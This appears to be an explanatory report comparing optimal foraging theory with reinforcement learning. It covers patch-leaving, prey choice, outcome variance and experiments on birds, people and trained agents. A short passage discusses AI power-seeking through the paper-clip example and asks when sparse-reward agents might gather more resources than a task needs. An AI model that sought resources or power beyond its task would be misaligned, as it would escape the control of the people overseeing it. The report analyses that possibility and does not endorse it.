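# What optimal foraging theory predicts about exploration and resource-seeking in sparse-reward agents

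## Foragers and reward-trained agents: the terms of the comparison

Optimal foraging theory is the branch of behavioural ecology that models how an animal should search for food, how long it should stay where it has found some, and how much it should store. Ecologists have built these models since the late 1960s, assuming that natural selection has brought behaviour close to the best possible in the circumstances. Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use numerical rewards to improve an artificial agent's behaviour. The two fields share much of their mathematics and a basic problem, which is that the animal or agent must spend time and effort now for a return that comes late or not at all.

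That problem is worst for agents whose rewards are rare. Animals often go a long time between meals, so their behaviour may help predict what such agents will do. This report asks whether training on rare rewards pushes an agent towards risky exploration or towards accumulating resources. It also asks whether either would amount to power-seeking, meaning action to gain or keep a general ability to achieve goals, beyond what the present task needs. Few published works connect foraging theory with reinforcement learning, and the two fields use several of the same words with different meanings.

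### What a foraging model contains

A foraging model specifies a decision (what the forager controls), a currency (the quantity the modeller assumes it maximises) and constraints (whatever limits the other two). *Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990) describes the field's two basic models in these terms. In the patch model, a patch is a place whose yield falls as the forager uses it, such as a berry bush where a small bird feeds. The decision is how long to stay at each kind of bush. The currency is the long-run average rate of net energy intake, which is energy gained minus energy spent, divided by total time, including travel. The constraints are that the bird cannot feed at one bush while searching for the next, that it meets bushes one at a time and at random, and that its total gain from each bush starts at zero and eventually levels off. The marginal value theorem gives the best staying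 time under these assumptions. The prey model uses the same currency, but the decision is whether to attack each kind of food item when the forager meets it.

Stephens and a co-author tabulated 125 studies of optimal foraging models and found only 11 whose results unambiguously fit the predicted numbers, though about 64% of the studies had not set out to test numerical predictions. Some predictions about the direction of an effect have done far better. When applied to machines, the theory will therefore probably be more reliable for predicting the direction of a change in behaviour than its exact size.

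The basic foraging models assume a completely informed forager. It already knows how rich the food patches are and how far apart they are, and it doesn't use anything it might learn along the way. It never explores, because it has nothing to find out. Exploration enters foraging theory only with later models in which the forager has incomplete information, as a machine agent usually does at the start.

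### How reinforcement learning works

Now put an artificial agent in a maze with a goal square somewhere in it. At each step the agent is in some state (its position, say) and takes an action (a direction). The environment returns a new state and a reward, here 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts it so as to raise the expected return, which is the average, over everything that might happen, of the rewards added up. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step *t* as

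G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point 15 steps away counts as 0.86 and a point 17 steps away as 0.84, so the shorter route wins. Discounting also has a second reading, on which 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A bird that a hawk may take at any moment has the same reason to want its berries soon.

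In a corridor of three squares with the goal at one end, the value of each step depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, only the square next to the goal has any value. At γ = 0.9, a step towards the goal is worth 1 from the nearest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the farthest. At γ = 1, both directions from the middle square are worth 1, because the agent can still turn round and reach the goal later, and it gains no extra reward by hurrying. A discounted sum also differs from the rate that foraging theorists maximise. For tasks that never end, Murphy replaces the sum with average reward per step, which is much closer to that rate.

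*Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, 2019) shows that a foraging bird and an agent in a maze fit the same formal scheme. The bird must survive the winter, and each day it chooses where to feed. Its state is its energy level, and its actions are the available locations, which differ in their spread of energy returns and in the probability of death by predator. The reward depends on whether the bird survives the day. It starves if its energy falls below a threshold, and above some level extra fat does more harm than good. The best policy assigns a location to every energy level on every day of the season. Ecologists usually compute this policy backwards from the last day, which requires knowing all the probabilities beforehand. Reinforcement learning approximates it from real or simulated experience.

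As Frankenhuis and colleagues point out, the two fields draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. Ecologists treat the whole organism as the agent, whereas reinforcement learning counts the body as part of the environment, so a bird's own fat is part of the world the agent acts on. The reinforcement learning convention is useful for thinking about reserves (resources held beyond present need) because it treats fat, hidden seeds and money in an account the same way.

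### Two meanings of "sparse"

In a sparse environment, food or other targets lie far apart. A sparse reward is a training signal that is zero on almost every step. Either can occur without the other. A small maze that gives a single point after hundreds of wandering steps has a sparse reward, though its squares are all close together. The reward in a huge maze is dense if the trainer gives the agent a little for every step nearer the exit.

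An environment can have gaps between its resources and still give agents frequent reward. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) put agents in a virtual field with two patches and rewarded them only inside the patches. On average, the agents travelled for about 58 steps between patches and stayed in each for about 122, so they received some reward on roughly two steps in three.

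Foraging theory is about sparse environments. Its theorems concern which behavior is advantageous when targets are far apart, and they do not directly concern a learning algorithm that seldom gets feedback. An argument that agents with sparse rewards will behave like animals in poor habitats therefore needs a further reason to connect the two cases.

The main sparse-reward agents today are language models trained on tasks that a program can check. In the usual setup, which *Explorer-Zero* (2026) formalizes, the model alternates actions with observations until it finishes an attempt. A verifier then scores the attempt 0 or 1, for instance by running tests on the code the model wrote. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) stress in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that an attempt can make progress on dozens of subproblems, fail at the last stretch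 and still score zero. Success becomes much rarer as tasks get longer. If a task has *n* independent parts and the model gets each right with probability *p*, it gets the whole task right with probability *p* to the power *n*. For *p* = 0.9, that is about 35% with ten parts and about 0.5% with fifty. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a single success took more than 12 million attempts.

These models also usually differ from the maze agent in their discounting. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), trainers typically set the discount factor γ to 1 in this setting. Such a model is in the position of the agent in the middle of the corridor, and it gets no more reward for early success than for late success unless the trainer adds a limit or a penalty on length. Its environment need not be sparse, since a program's files may all be one command away even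 when the work is judged only once, at the end.

### What people call exploration

Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to learn something that may improve later choices. People discussing trained agents use the word, like "risk-taking", for behaviour with quite different causes.

Some exploration is randomness that the training method adds. Under the common "epsilon-greedy" rule, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but with a small probability it picks at random. Murphy shows that when this probability is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the apparently worse one 5% of the time, whether it estimates their values at 9 and 1 or at 5.1 and 4.9. This randomness doesn't reflect a preference in the policy, and the designer can switch it off. Language models get their variety by sampling each attempt from their own distribution over possible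 texts. If a correct answer has almost no probability under that distribution, the model may never produce it and so never receive a signal, a difficulty that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls an exploration bottleneck.

An agent can also learn to search. A trained policy placed in an unfamiliar maze might check each side passage before choosing a route, because checking led to reward in its training mazes. A bird does something similar when it circles a new valley before settling on a bush. Murphy notes that policies with a memory typically do not plan to gather information, since they have no explicit representation of their own uncertainty, but that such behaviour can arise through meta-learning, which is training across many tasks so that the agent learns how to tackle a new one. Designers can also add an exploration bonus, which is extra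 reward during training for reaching new or unpredictable situations. The bonus is part of the training method, but the search behaviour it teaches may persist after training.

Foragers also gather resources for later use. A bird that takes berries from a familiar bush and stores them in cracks in bark learns nothing by doing so, and whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how useful the berries will be in January. Gathering and exploring can look alike to an observer because both involve forgoing immediate reward, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

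Scarcity does not automatically favour exploration either, and the best policy in a sparse environment may be to stay put. Frankenhuis and colleagues observe that where locations are far apart, or travel between them is dangerous, the losses from exploring may always exceed the gains from finding somewhere better.

### Outcome variance and danger

"Risk" is the most confusing of the shared words. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) uses it for outcome variance, the spread of possible rewards around their mean. Its standard case is a choice between one unit of food for certain and an even chance of two units or none. But when Frankenhuis and colleagues call a habitat risky, they mean that predators kill birds there. This is danger, the chance of death, damage or irreversible loss. A bush that bears either twenty berries or none has outcome variance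 even with no hawk nearby, while a bush under a hawk's perch is dangerous even if it always bears exactly ten.

An animal that maximises its average rate of intake should be indifferent to variance. Stephens gives the example of two options that both yield an average of 10 joules a minute, one with a standard deviation of 10 joules and the other with a standard deviation of 1,000. The basic models give no reason to prefer either, but real animals do have preferences. Like the model forager, an agent trained to maximise expected return has, by definition, no reason to prefer one option over the other.

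If an attempt earns a pass-or-fail reward of 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*). Any two strategies with the same chance of success therefore have the same variance, so an agent cannot choose between them on that basis. It can be variance-prone only about something that helps determine whether it passes, such as points, money or time remaining. The best-known account of when an agent should be variance-prone is the energy budget rule, which predicts that a forager will gamble when it expects to fall short of its needs.

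Choosing a gamble is also not enough to show that an animal is variance-prone. Houston and Rosenström discuss an experiment in which dogs and wolves chose between a pellet of dry food and a gamble that yielded either a food they liked better or a stone. The wolves preferred the gamble, but this may have been because it was worth more on average, even counting the stones. Likewise, an agent that enters an unknown passage may do so because it expects more reward there.

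### What corresponds to what

The most explicit translation between the fields concerns patches and comes from *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025). The paper equates energy gained with accumulated reward, and travel time with the distance between patches, since its agent moves one square per step. It sets the energy used in travel to zero. The last two rows of the table are inferences rather than published equations.

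| Foraging | Reinforcement learning | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained | Accumulated reward (Fonseca and colleagues) | A body burns energy; a score only adds up |
| Travel time | Distance between patches (Fonseca and colleagues) | Travel uses up steps but no energy |
| Energy reserves | Part of the environment's state (Frankenhuis and colleagues) | Many agents have nothing to store |
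| Starvation | Episode end | Another episode follows, and the policy survives |
| Natural selection | Training | Selection favours fitness; reward only updates a policy |

Starvation matches the end of an episode less closely than it seems. In the simulated field that Wispinski and colleagues built, every episode lasts 3,600 steps whatever the agent does, so its end is more like nightfall than death. Even in tasks where falling into a pit ends the episode, the agent loses only what it might still have earned in that run. The same policy then starts again at the entrance, perhaps slightly improved by the fall, whereas a bird that dies can't learn from its death.

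Selection and training both change behaviour according to results, but this likeness is also partial. Fitness is success in leaving descendants, and lineages that do badly at it disappear. Reward is a number the trainer assigns to an outcome, which the algorithm uses to adjust an existing policy. Frankenhuis and colleagues instead compare reinforcement learning to the learning an animal does within its lifetime. In that comparison, natural selection shapes the reward system by which the animal learns, and its nearest counterpart is the person who writes the reward function. In both comparisons, an animal or agent need not pursue the measure that shaped it. The bird looks for sweet berries and has no notion of descendants. A maze agent may have learned to head for green squares because the goal was always green in training. A theorem about what maximises reward therefore predicts a policy's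 behaviour only to the extent that training has found that maximum, and only where the learned habits still suit the environment.

Fitness is also averaged differently from expected return. Suppose a lineage triples in good years and shrinks to a fifth of its size in bad ones, and both are equally common. Its yearly multiplier averages 1.6, but one good and one bad year leave it at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size, so it eventually dies out. A rival that grows by a steady 10% a year outlasts it. Frankenhuis and colleagues recommend the geometric mean, which captures this compounding, as the measure of long-term fitness, and note that studies of evolved reward systems have relied on the arithmetic mean. Ordinary training uses the arithmetic mean of return over episodes, which would favour the first lineage. Where evolution has made animals cautious for this reason, their caution doesn't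 imply that a trained agent will be cautious too.

The familiar illustration of power-seeking, which Murphy repeats from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an agent that is rewarded for making as many paper clips as possible and turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory. That reward is not sparse, and it grows with every clip. A pass-or-fail reward cannot exceed 1, so if an agent trained on it comes to seek more resources than its task needs, there must be another reason. For example, a larger store might make a pass more likely, or training might have rewarded a habit of gathering that persists where it no longer helps.

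## When to leave a patch that is running out

A bird at a berry bush finds berries more slowly as it strips the branches. It wastes time flying between bushes if it leaves too early and picking over bare twigs if it leaves too late. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out the best moment to leave for a forager that maximises its long-run rate of gain. According to his result, the marginal value theorem, the bird should stay longer at each bush when the bushes are farther apart, although one might expect a forager in a barren place to move around restlessly.

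### Deriving the rule

Suppose that all patches are alike. A forager that stays in one for a time *T* gains *g*(*T*), and the journey to the next patch takes a time τ and brings in nothing. Each round of feeding and travelling lasts *T* + τ, so the long-run rate is

R(T) = g(T) / (T + τ)

The gain *g* starts at zero, climbs, and levels off as the patch empties. Very short stays give a low rate because travel takes up nearly all the time, and very long stays give a low rate because the patch is almost bare. The best stay lies between them, at the top of the curve, where the slope of *R* is zero. That slope is

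dR/dT = [g′(T)(T + τ) − g(T)] / (T + τ)²

where *g*′(*T*) is the patch's yield at the moment *T*. The slope is zero when

g′(T) = g(T) / (T + τ) = R(T)

The forager should therefore leave when the patch's current yield has fallen to the forager's long-run average rate. Staying longer raises that average while the patch yields more than it, and lowers it once the patch yields less. Charnov called this threshold the "average capture rate for the habitat" (quoted in Dunning, 1988, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*).

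Real habitats mix good patches with bad ones. Fonseca and colleagues set out Charnov's general version, in which a fraction P(i) of patches is of type *i* and each unit of travel costs energy *c*:

R = [Σ P(i) g(i) − τc] / [τ + Σ P(i) T(i)]

Here g(i) is the net gain from a stay of length T(i) in a patch of type *i*. Differentiating with respect to one T(i), with the others held fixed, gives the same condition as before, that the patch's yield on departure must equal *R*. Because *R* is the same across the habitat, the forager should leave rich and poor patches at the same yield. It stays longer in rich patches only because their yield takes longer to fall to *R*. It should skip any patch whose yield starts below *R*.

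### An example with numbers

Let the yield fall by 1% a step, as it does in the simulated fields that Fonseca's group and Wispinski and colleagues built. After *T* steps it is r₀e^(−0.01T), where r₀ is the yield of a fresh patch, and the total gain is 100r₀(1 − e^(−0.01T)). When these go into the leaving rule, r₀ cancels. Writing *x* for 0.01*T* and *y* for 0.01τ leaves

e^(−x) = (1 − e^(−x)) / (x + y)

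and multiplying both sides by (x + y)e^x turns this into

e^x − 1 − x = y

For a journey of 50 steps, *y* is 0.5 and *x* comes out at about 0.86, which means a stay of 86 steps.

| Journey (steps) | Best stay (steps) | Yield on leaving, compared with a fresh patch | Share of the patch's food taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 66% | 34% |
| 50 | 86 | 42% | 58% |
| 200 | 151 | 22% | 78% |

In the sparsest of these worlds, the forager sets out on a journey about three times every thousand steps, compared with seven times when each journey takes 50 steps. It still spends more of its time travelling (57% compared with 37%) because each journey is much longer. Scarcity makes the forager slower to leave a patch, but someone who measured only the distance it covered could conclude the opposite.

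Halving the yield of every patch makes the environment poorer but does not change the best stay, because r₀ cancels. The best stay gets longer when travel takes longer, or when the other patches get worse and the current one does not. Energy that the forager uses at the same constant rate while feeding and travelling also has no effect. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (Davidson and El Hady, 2018) includes this energy use, but it appears on both sides of the leaving condition and cancels.

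A forager can follow this rule without knowing its long-run rate in advance, even though that rate depends on when it leaves. It can compare its current yield with a running average instead. With a 50-step journey, a forager that starts by staying 200 steps at a time averages 35% of a fresh patch's yield. If it then leaves whenever the yield drops to its latest average, its stays shorten to 106 steps, then 87, then 86. Because the rule can work from a running average, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026), in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, call it "model-free", a reinforcement learning term for choosing by past reward without simulating the consequences of each action.

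Small errors in departure time lower the long-run rate only slightly, and leaving too late lowers it less than leaving too early by the same amount. In the 50-step case, staying 34 steps too long lowers the rate by about 3%, while leaving 34 steps too soon lowers it by about 6%. Selection or training that acts on the rate alone will therefore correct a modest delay only weakly. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured in animals, but they matter for interpreting the experiments because a forager can miss the predicted time by a wide margin and still eat almost as well.

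### Which items are worth taking

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to stop for an item of food. Suppose an item yields *e* units of energy and takes *h* seconds to catch, open and swallow. In that time the forager could have earned *Rh* on average by continuing to search. So the item is worth taking if *e* is greater than *Rh*, which means its gain per second of handling, *e*/*h*, exceeds the long-run rate *R*.

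Suppose a bird eats moths worth 10 units, which take 5 seconds each to handle, and beetles worth 4 units, which take 4 seconds. A moth yields 2 units per second of handling and a beetle yields 1. If the bird finds a moth after every 2 seconds of searching, it gains 10 units every 7 seconds from moths alone, or about 1.4 a second, and should ignore every beetle. If it has to search 10 seconds for each moth, it gains only about 0.7 a second and should take every beetle it meets. Foragers should therefore be less choosy in poor environments, a point the ecologist Robert MacArthur made in an early account cited in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989). The decision doesn't depend on how common beetles are, so the bird should ignore even a swarm of them as long as moths are common enough.

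Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the great tit (Parus major)*, tested the rule by letting five captive birds pick profitable and unprofitable pieces of mealworm off a moving belt. When both kinds were rare, the birds took them without preference. When the profitable pieces were common, the birds became selective. The rule requires a forager to take a given kind of item always or never, but the birds did not switch in a single step. The rule predicted the direction of the change but not its exact form, as is common in this field.

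Longer stays and broader diets have the same cause. In a poor environment, a forager would gain less by searching elsewhere, so it loses less by staying at a half-empty bush or handling a difficult beetle. Both changes make it use more of the food it finds, but neither requires it to store any.

### What the forager has to know beforehand

Charnov's forager, like those in other basic models, already knows its habitat. Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd note in *Patch leaving in humans* (2008) that the theorem gives the best policy only once the forager has learnt how the prey are distributed. According to Eliassen (2009), models of this kind often don't explain how the forager comes to behave optimally.

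Under the theorem, a bird that leaves a bush with 42% of the berries still on it does so to get food faster, not to explore. It already knows how rich other bushes are on average and doesn't expect to learn anything by moving. An artificial agent that leaves a depleted area may be doing the same, so its departure alone is not evidence of curiosity.

The theorem also treats gain as a smooth flow, while most real food comes in pieces. A woodpecker that has found nothing for ten seconds cannot tell what the tree's current yield is. Green recounts that the original test of a version of the theorem, by Krebs, Ryan and Charnov, compared three simple policies: leave after a fixed number of finds, after a fixed time, or after a fixed time without a find. Later theorists showed that the best policy of the three depends on how the prey are distributed among patches. If every patch starts with the same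 number of prey, each find means that fewer are left, and leaving after a fixed number of finds works best. If prey are scattered at random, leaving after a fixed time is best. If they are strongly clumped, a find suggests that the patch is rich, so the forager does better to stay until it has gone a fixed time without a find.

Green considers a case where prey are clumped, so that patches hold five on average but about 30% of them hold none. Searching a whole patch takes one unit of time, and traveling to the next one takes a tenth of a unit. A forager that searches every patch completely finds about 4.5 prey per unit of time. One that leaves a patch if it has found too few prey by certain times finds about 8.1.

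A fresh patch in this example has an expected yield of 5 per unit of time, below the long-run rate of 8.1. If the forager compared only these two rates, it would leave every patch on arrival and starve. It should search briefly anyway, because a find in the first twentieth of a time unit raises the expected yield to 10. Finding nothing in that time lowers it to 3.3. This search is exploration in the strict sense, since the forager accepts a low yield to learn whether to stay.

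A fairly direct inference from the models is that an agent whose reward is zero on almost every step is closer to Green's forager than to Charnov's. A long run of zeros could mean that a place is exhausted or that the agent has not yet finished something there. Unless its other observations help, the agent cannot compare its current yield with anything.

### Tests on birds and people

Cowie published one of the first quantitative tests of the theorem in 1977, using great tits in an aviary. He gave them several patches of equal initial quality and varied the time and effort needed to move between them. The birds stayed longer in a patch when travel took longer, as the theorem predicts, but the exact times fitted less well. In the review *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, Nonacs (2001) reports that the birds sometimes left earlier than predicted but more often left later.

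In 1984, Kacelnik trained wild parent starlings to collect mealworms for their chicks from a dispenser that imitated a patch running out by making them wait longer for each successive worm. He varied the travel time by changing the distance between the dispenser and the nest. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) reports that the theorem accurately predicted how the average load grew with the average journey. Nonacs notes, however, that individual stays in the same experiment varied widely, that the birds overstayed more often than they left early, and that a model in which parents maximise energy for chick growth fitted best. The two accounts are compatible, because averages can follow a predicted curve while single visits scatter around it, but the second suggests that the plain rate of intake was not quite what the parents were maximising.

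Kacelnik held the journey constant within each session, so his birds could have produced the right averages by reacting only to the last flight, without computing a long-run rate. Cuthill and his co-authors separated the two possibilities in the laboratory by making journeys unpredictable. A starling had to fly between two perches either 5 or 60 times, at random, before it could use a feeder. It then had to make more and more hops for each reward, with food arriving after 1, 3, 7, 14, 28, 54 and 106 hops in total. Since the last journey did not predict the next, a bird maximising its long-run rate should have ignored it and responded to the average. But the six birds consistently took more food after a long journey than after a short one, and earlier journeys had no effect.

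The birds may have been hungrier after 60 flights, or had more room in their crops. To test the second possibility, Cuthill and colleagues gave six other starlings a feeder that paid out after every fifth hop and stopped after five rewards. These birds took equal amounts after long and short journeys, as rate maximisation predicts, so the researchers rejected crop capacity as the explanation. The starlings seem to follow a short-memory rule that matches the theorem in steady conditions but not in fluctuating ones. A trained agent could likewise pass a test in one environment using a rule that fails in another.

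In the quantitative tests that Nonacs gathered, animals usually stayed in a patch longer than the theorem prescribes. Animals differed from the predicted optimum in 23 of 26 studies, and in 19 of those 23 the usual error was overstaying. In two studies early and late departures were about equally common, and in the other two the animals tended to leave too soon. Seven further studies also conflicted with the theorem, but their data did not show in which direction. The size of the error varied a good deal. Bluegill sunfish moving in turn between four patches stayed between 4% and 157% too long on average, while in a later laboratory study 11 of 12 starlings stayed exactly as long as predicted. Nonacs did not recheck the assumptions and calculations behind each study, so the tally is better evidence of the usual direction of the error than of its typical size.

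People show a similar pattern. In 2015 Constantino and Daw published a foraging task in which people could harvest a shrinking reward or accept a delay to reach a fresh source. Zalabak and her co-authors cite it as evidence that people leave at a threshold consistent with the theorem, while Wispinski's group lists it among the tasks in which people overstay. These can both be true, because people may use the kind of rule the theorem describes but set the threshold too low. People do not always overstay, however. Wispinski's group also cites research on mushroom gatherers whose searching agreed with the theorem.

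### Why foragers stay too long

Nonacs argues that imprecision alone would produce errors in both directions, so a consistent delay in leaving suggests that the theorem omits something. His main candidates are danger and the forager's condition. He simulated an animal that moves among patches, some of which hide a motionless predator. The animal has a 5% chance of dying on each journey and a 10% chance of meeting a predator in its first period in a new patch. That chance then falls, because each quiet period makes it more likely that the patch is safe. Moving to a new patch therefore carries about a one-in-seven risk of death by the end of the animal's first period there, whereas by the tenth period in the same patch the risk per period is below 2%. The best policies in these simulations also took account of the animal's energy level, and they consistently involved longer stays than the theorem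 predicts.

The result depends on where the danger lies. An active hunter that is more likely to find a bird the longer the bird stays would presumably favour earlier departures, and Nonacs lists the predator's behaviour among the things a forecaster has to specify. Danger also cannot directly explain why pigeons in a laboratory or people at a screen overstay, though the pigeons might be carrying over habits that suit the wild. An artificial agent that cannot die has no such reason to stay unless its training included comparable losses.

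A well-fed animal has less to gain from eating more. In Davidson and El Hady's model, the value of food therefore depends on how much energy the animal has, which leads the model to predict overstaying when food is plentiful. Some of the studies in Nonacs's table fit this idea. Blue jays overstayed more if experimenters had fed them beforehand, and downy woodpeckers searched too many empty holes, especially when the habitat was rich. But pigeons in another experiment overstayed more when the habitat was poorer, so being well fed is at best part of the explanation.

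Other researchers attribute the delay to incomplete knowledge. In an experiment that Harhen and Bornstein published in 2023, people had to work out from the rewards which kind of patch they were in. According to Zalabak and colleagues' summary, uncertainty during this learning could explain the overstaying. Parasitic wasps in one of the studies that Nonacs reviewed also stayed too long in poor patches, but did so less as they gained experience, which fits a learning explanation. Uncertainty could also favour leaving, because a forager that knows little about other places might have good reason to explore them. The explanation therefore works best when the forager is unsure about its current patch, as in Green's example, where a short search that looks wasteful can reveal that the patch is rich.

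Some apparent errors may come from applying the theorem to situations it does not describe. It assumes that a forager who leaves a patch arrives at a random new one, whereas people usually know where they are going. Zalabak's group recruited 150 adults and analysed the 127 who met their criteria. Participants had 30 minutes to collect coins from treasure chests on three islands. Each harvest took 3 seconds and yielded on average 12% less than the one before, and each voyage took 10 seconds. The starting value of every island drifted slowly up or down throughout the game. Participants leaving an island chose between two boats. Each boat went to its usual island 80% of the time and to the other boat's usual island 20% of the time.

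The more participants could expect to earn on the other islands, the earlier they left. The effect was stronger in those whose choice of boats showed that they were using the map of likely routes. Simulations indicated that taking the alternatives into account earned extra coins, though how many depended on how randomly a person chose. Departing from the theorem was sensible here because the islands' values changed over time whatever the participants did, and slowly enough for a recent observation to stay informative. Cuthill's group had reached a similar conclusion about journeys. Recent conditions are the better guide when they change over time and persist for a while, and otherwise the long-run average is better. But knowledge of alternatives produces early departures as readily as late ones, so it cannot explain why the errors in Nonacs's review tend towards staying too long.

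Imprecise timing may contribute more to late departures than Nonacs allows. Leaving too early reduces a forager's rate of food intake more than leaving too late by the same amount, so a forager that cannot time its exits exactly should aim a little late. In the example with a 50-step journey, if the actual stay is 34 steps shorter than intended half the time and 34 steps longer the other half, the best intended stay rises from 86 steps to about 95. Foragers would then consistently stay late even with no predators and full knowledge of the habitat. But timing errors of that size could not account for fish that stay more than twice as long as predicted.

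Another possible reason trained agents stay too long in a patch is that designers usually define return with discounted future rewards. A fresh patch lies several unrewarded steps away, so a discount factor below 1 reduces its value, while the next reward in the current patch counts almost in full. As Wispinski and colleagues point out, an agent that maximises discounted reward should therefore stay longer than the theorem prescribes, even if it knows its environment perfectly and never makes a mistake.

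## Whether trained agents leave when the theorem says

To follow the marginal value theorem, an agent has to compare its current rate of reward with its average rate over many patches and the travel between them. Most learning algorithms don't store this average. They estimate the value of each situation as a discounted sum of future rewards, so a single estimate has to cover both the next step and events a hundred steps away.

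Wispinski and colleagues point to two further difficulties. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try leaving at many stages of depletion to learn which is best, and it has to complete a journey each time to see the result. The best moment to leave also changes with the distance between patches, so the agent cannot just memorise a number of steps.

### Learning with a running average

One family of algorithms does store the average. In R-learning, which Anton Schwartz published in 1993, the agent judges each reward by how far it exceeds the average of past rewards, r̄. The value of a state *s* is the expected sum

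R(s) = [r(t) − r̄] + [r(t+1) − r̄] + …

and after each step the agent updates its average:

new r̄ = κ r̄ + (1 − κ) r(t)

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets how long the agent remembers past rewards. When κ is near 1, old rewards fade slowly and r̄ approaches the long-run reward rate.

In the earlier example, a fresh patch yields 1, the yield falls by 1% a step, and the journey between patches takes 50 steps. The best long-run rate is then 0.42. Each step of the journey scores −0.42, so the agent loses about 21 points on the way. The first step in a fresh patch scores +0.58, and later steps score less as the patch empties, until the score reaches zero after 86 steps. By then the agent has regained the 21 points. Another step would score below zero, so the agent leaves when the theorem predicts.

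Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues (2020), in *R-learning in actor-critic model offers a biologically relevant mechanism*, compared networks trained this way with thirsty mice. The mice ran between two ports. At each port, every drop of water was 80% the size of the one before, and the port was full again whenever a mouse returned from the other. In sessions where every visit began with a larger drop, the mice left while the drops were still relatively large, as the theorem predicts.

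The researchers then randomly set the first drop of each visit to 6, 12 or 18 microlitres. The session average did not depend on the latest visit, so a mouse that followed the theorem would always leave at the same drop size. But the mice left at larger drops when the visit had begun with a large one. The R-learning network did the same, because a large first drop raised its running average. A network trained on discounted reward left at a fixed drop size. The best fit to seven mice gave a κ of 0.87, which corresponds to a memory of roughly eight rewards. Recordings from the animals' dopamine neurons matched the learning signals of both networks about equally well, so the evidence for R-learning comes from the behaviour.

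Constantino and Daw had found something similar in people. In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, a threshold learned by averaging past rewards explained individual choices better than the standard method of learning discounted values. A stored average isn't necessary, though, because Shuvaev's group also proved that the best policy for a discounted learner approaches the theorem's as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

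The group suggests that a short memory also explains overstaying, because the average sinks along with the yield of the current patch. In steady conditions, though, a short memory seems to shorten stays. With a 50-step journey and a memory of about 100 steps, the agent in the example above leaves after 70 steps instead of 86, because its unrewarded journey has partly faded from the average, leaving the average too high. The group's formula for ports with a constant first drop also gives shorter stays for shorter memories. A fading average might explain why Cuthill's starlings responded to their last flight, but not why animals generally leave late.

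An agent's estimate of its average reward can also become inaccurate in large neural networks. Researchers have studied average-reward methods less than discounted ones (*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, 2026), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) identifies one cause of the inaccuracy. Many average-reward algorithms use the same prediction error to correct both the value estimates and the average. In a deep network, one update shifts many predictions at once, so the calculated error can differ from the actual change in the predictions. This difference enters the average and distorts the next error calculation. When Rojas and Lee trained agents on the video game Breakout, this could make the average diverge, whereas updating it from the actual change in the predictions kept it steadier. A forager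 whose estimated average was too low would stay in each patch too long, even if its objective exactly matched the theorem's.

### When the average is not enough

Knowing its exact average reward rate is enough for a forager to time its departures optimally only if patches refill before it returns. Zeraati, Oña Jodar and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Foraging by Learning the World Model*, considered three patches that a forager visits in a fixed order. Each reward lowers the chance of another in that patch, and the chance recovers gradually while the forager is elsewhere. The researchers computed the best policy from complete knowledge of the environment, using an average-reward version of the usual equations, and did not train an agent. They compared this policy with two simpler ones. One left each patch when the patch's yield fell to the forager's own average, and the other used whichever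 single threshold worked best.

When refilling was slow compared with travel, the best policy earned clearly more than either. It had no fixed threshold for leaving, and its choice depended on the current state of all three patches. In one example, the patches started with reward chances of 70%, 100% and 30%. The policy based on the theorem almost skipped the poorest patch, while the best policy spent more time there, probably because waiting let the other two recover. The best policy's advantage also appeared when all three patches were alike.

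A forager needs a model of its world, meaning some way to predict how the patches it cannot see are changing, unless patches are always full when it arrives. The published experiments with deep learning agents use the theorem as their standard, so they concern environments where patches are always full on arrival.

### Twelve agents in a simulated field

Shuvaev's networks could only choose to "stay" or "switch". Wispinski and colleagues ran the first test in which deep reinforcement learning agents had to move through a patchy world. They released it as a preprint in 2022 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Their virtual field was 32 metres square and had two patches, each a half-sphere 4 metres across. Entering one patch fully replenished the other.

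The agents could see the current yield, because each patch faded from white to black as it emptied. They also had distance sensors, a record of their last action and reward, and a recurrent memory. The researchers trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each. The distance between patches varied across training episodes. The learning algorithm was model-free, so the agents never trained on simulated futures.

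The agents learned to stay longer in a patch when patches were farther apart, as the theorem predicts. In tests at distances of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres, their stays averaged about 122 steps and grew by 9.6 steps for each extra metre. But they stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem prescribes (standard error 2.7), even though the benchmark was somewhat lenient. Wispinski's group calculated the leaving threshold from each agent's own average reward per step, so an agent that wandered between patches had a lower threshold than an efficient one and could therefore stay longer.

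### How discounting lengthens the stay

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to take one more step in its patch. Let *L* be the discounted value of leaving now, counting the journey and everything after it. The extra step brings in the current yield but delays everything in *L* by one step, which reduces it to γ*L*. The agent should therefore stay as long as

current yield > (1 − γ) L

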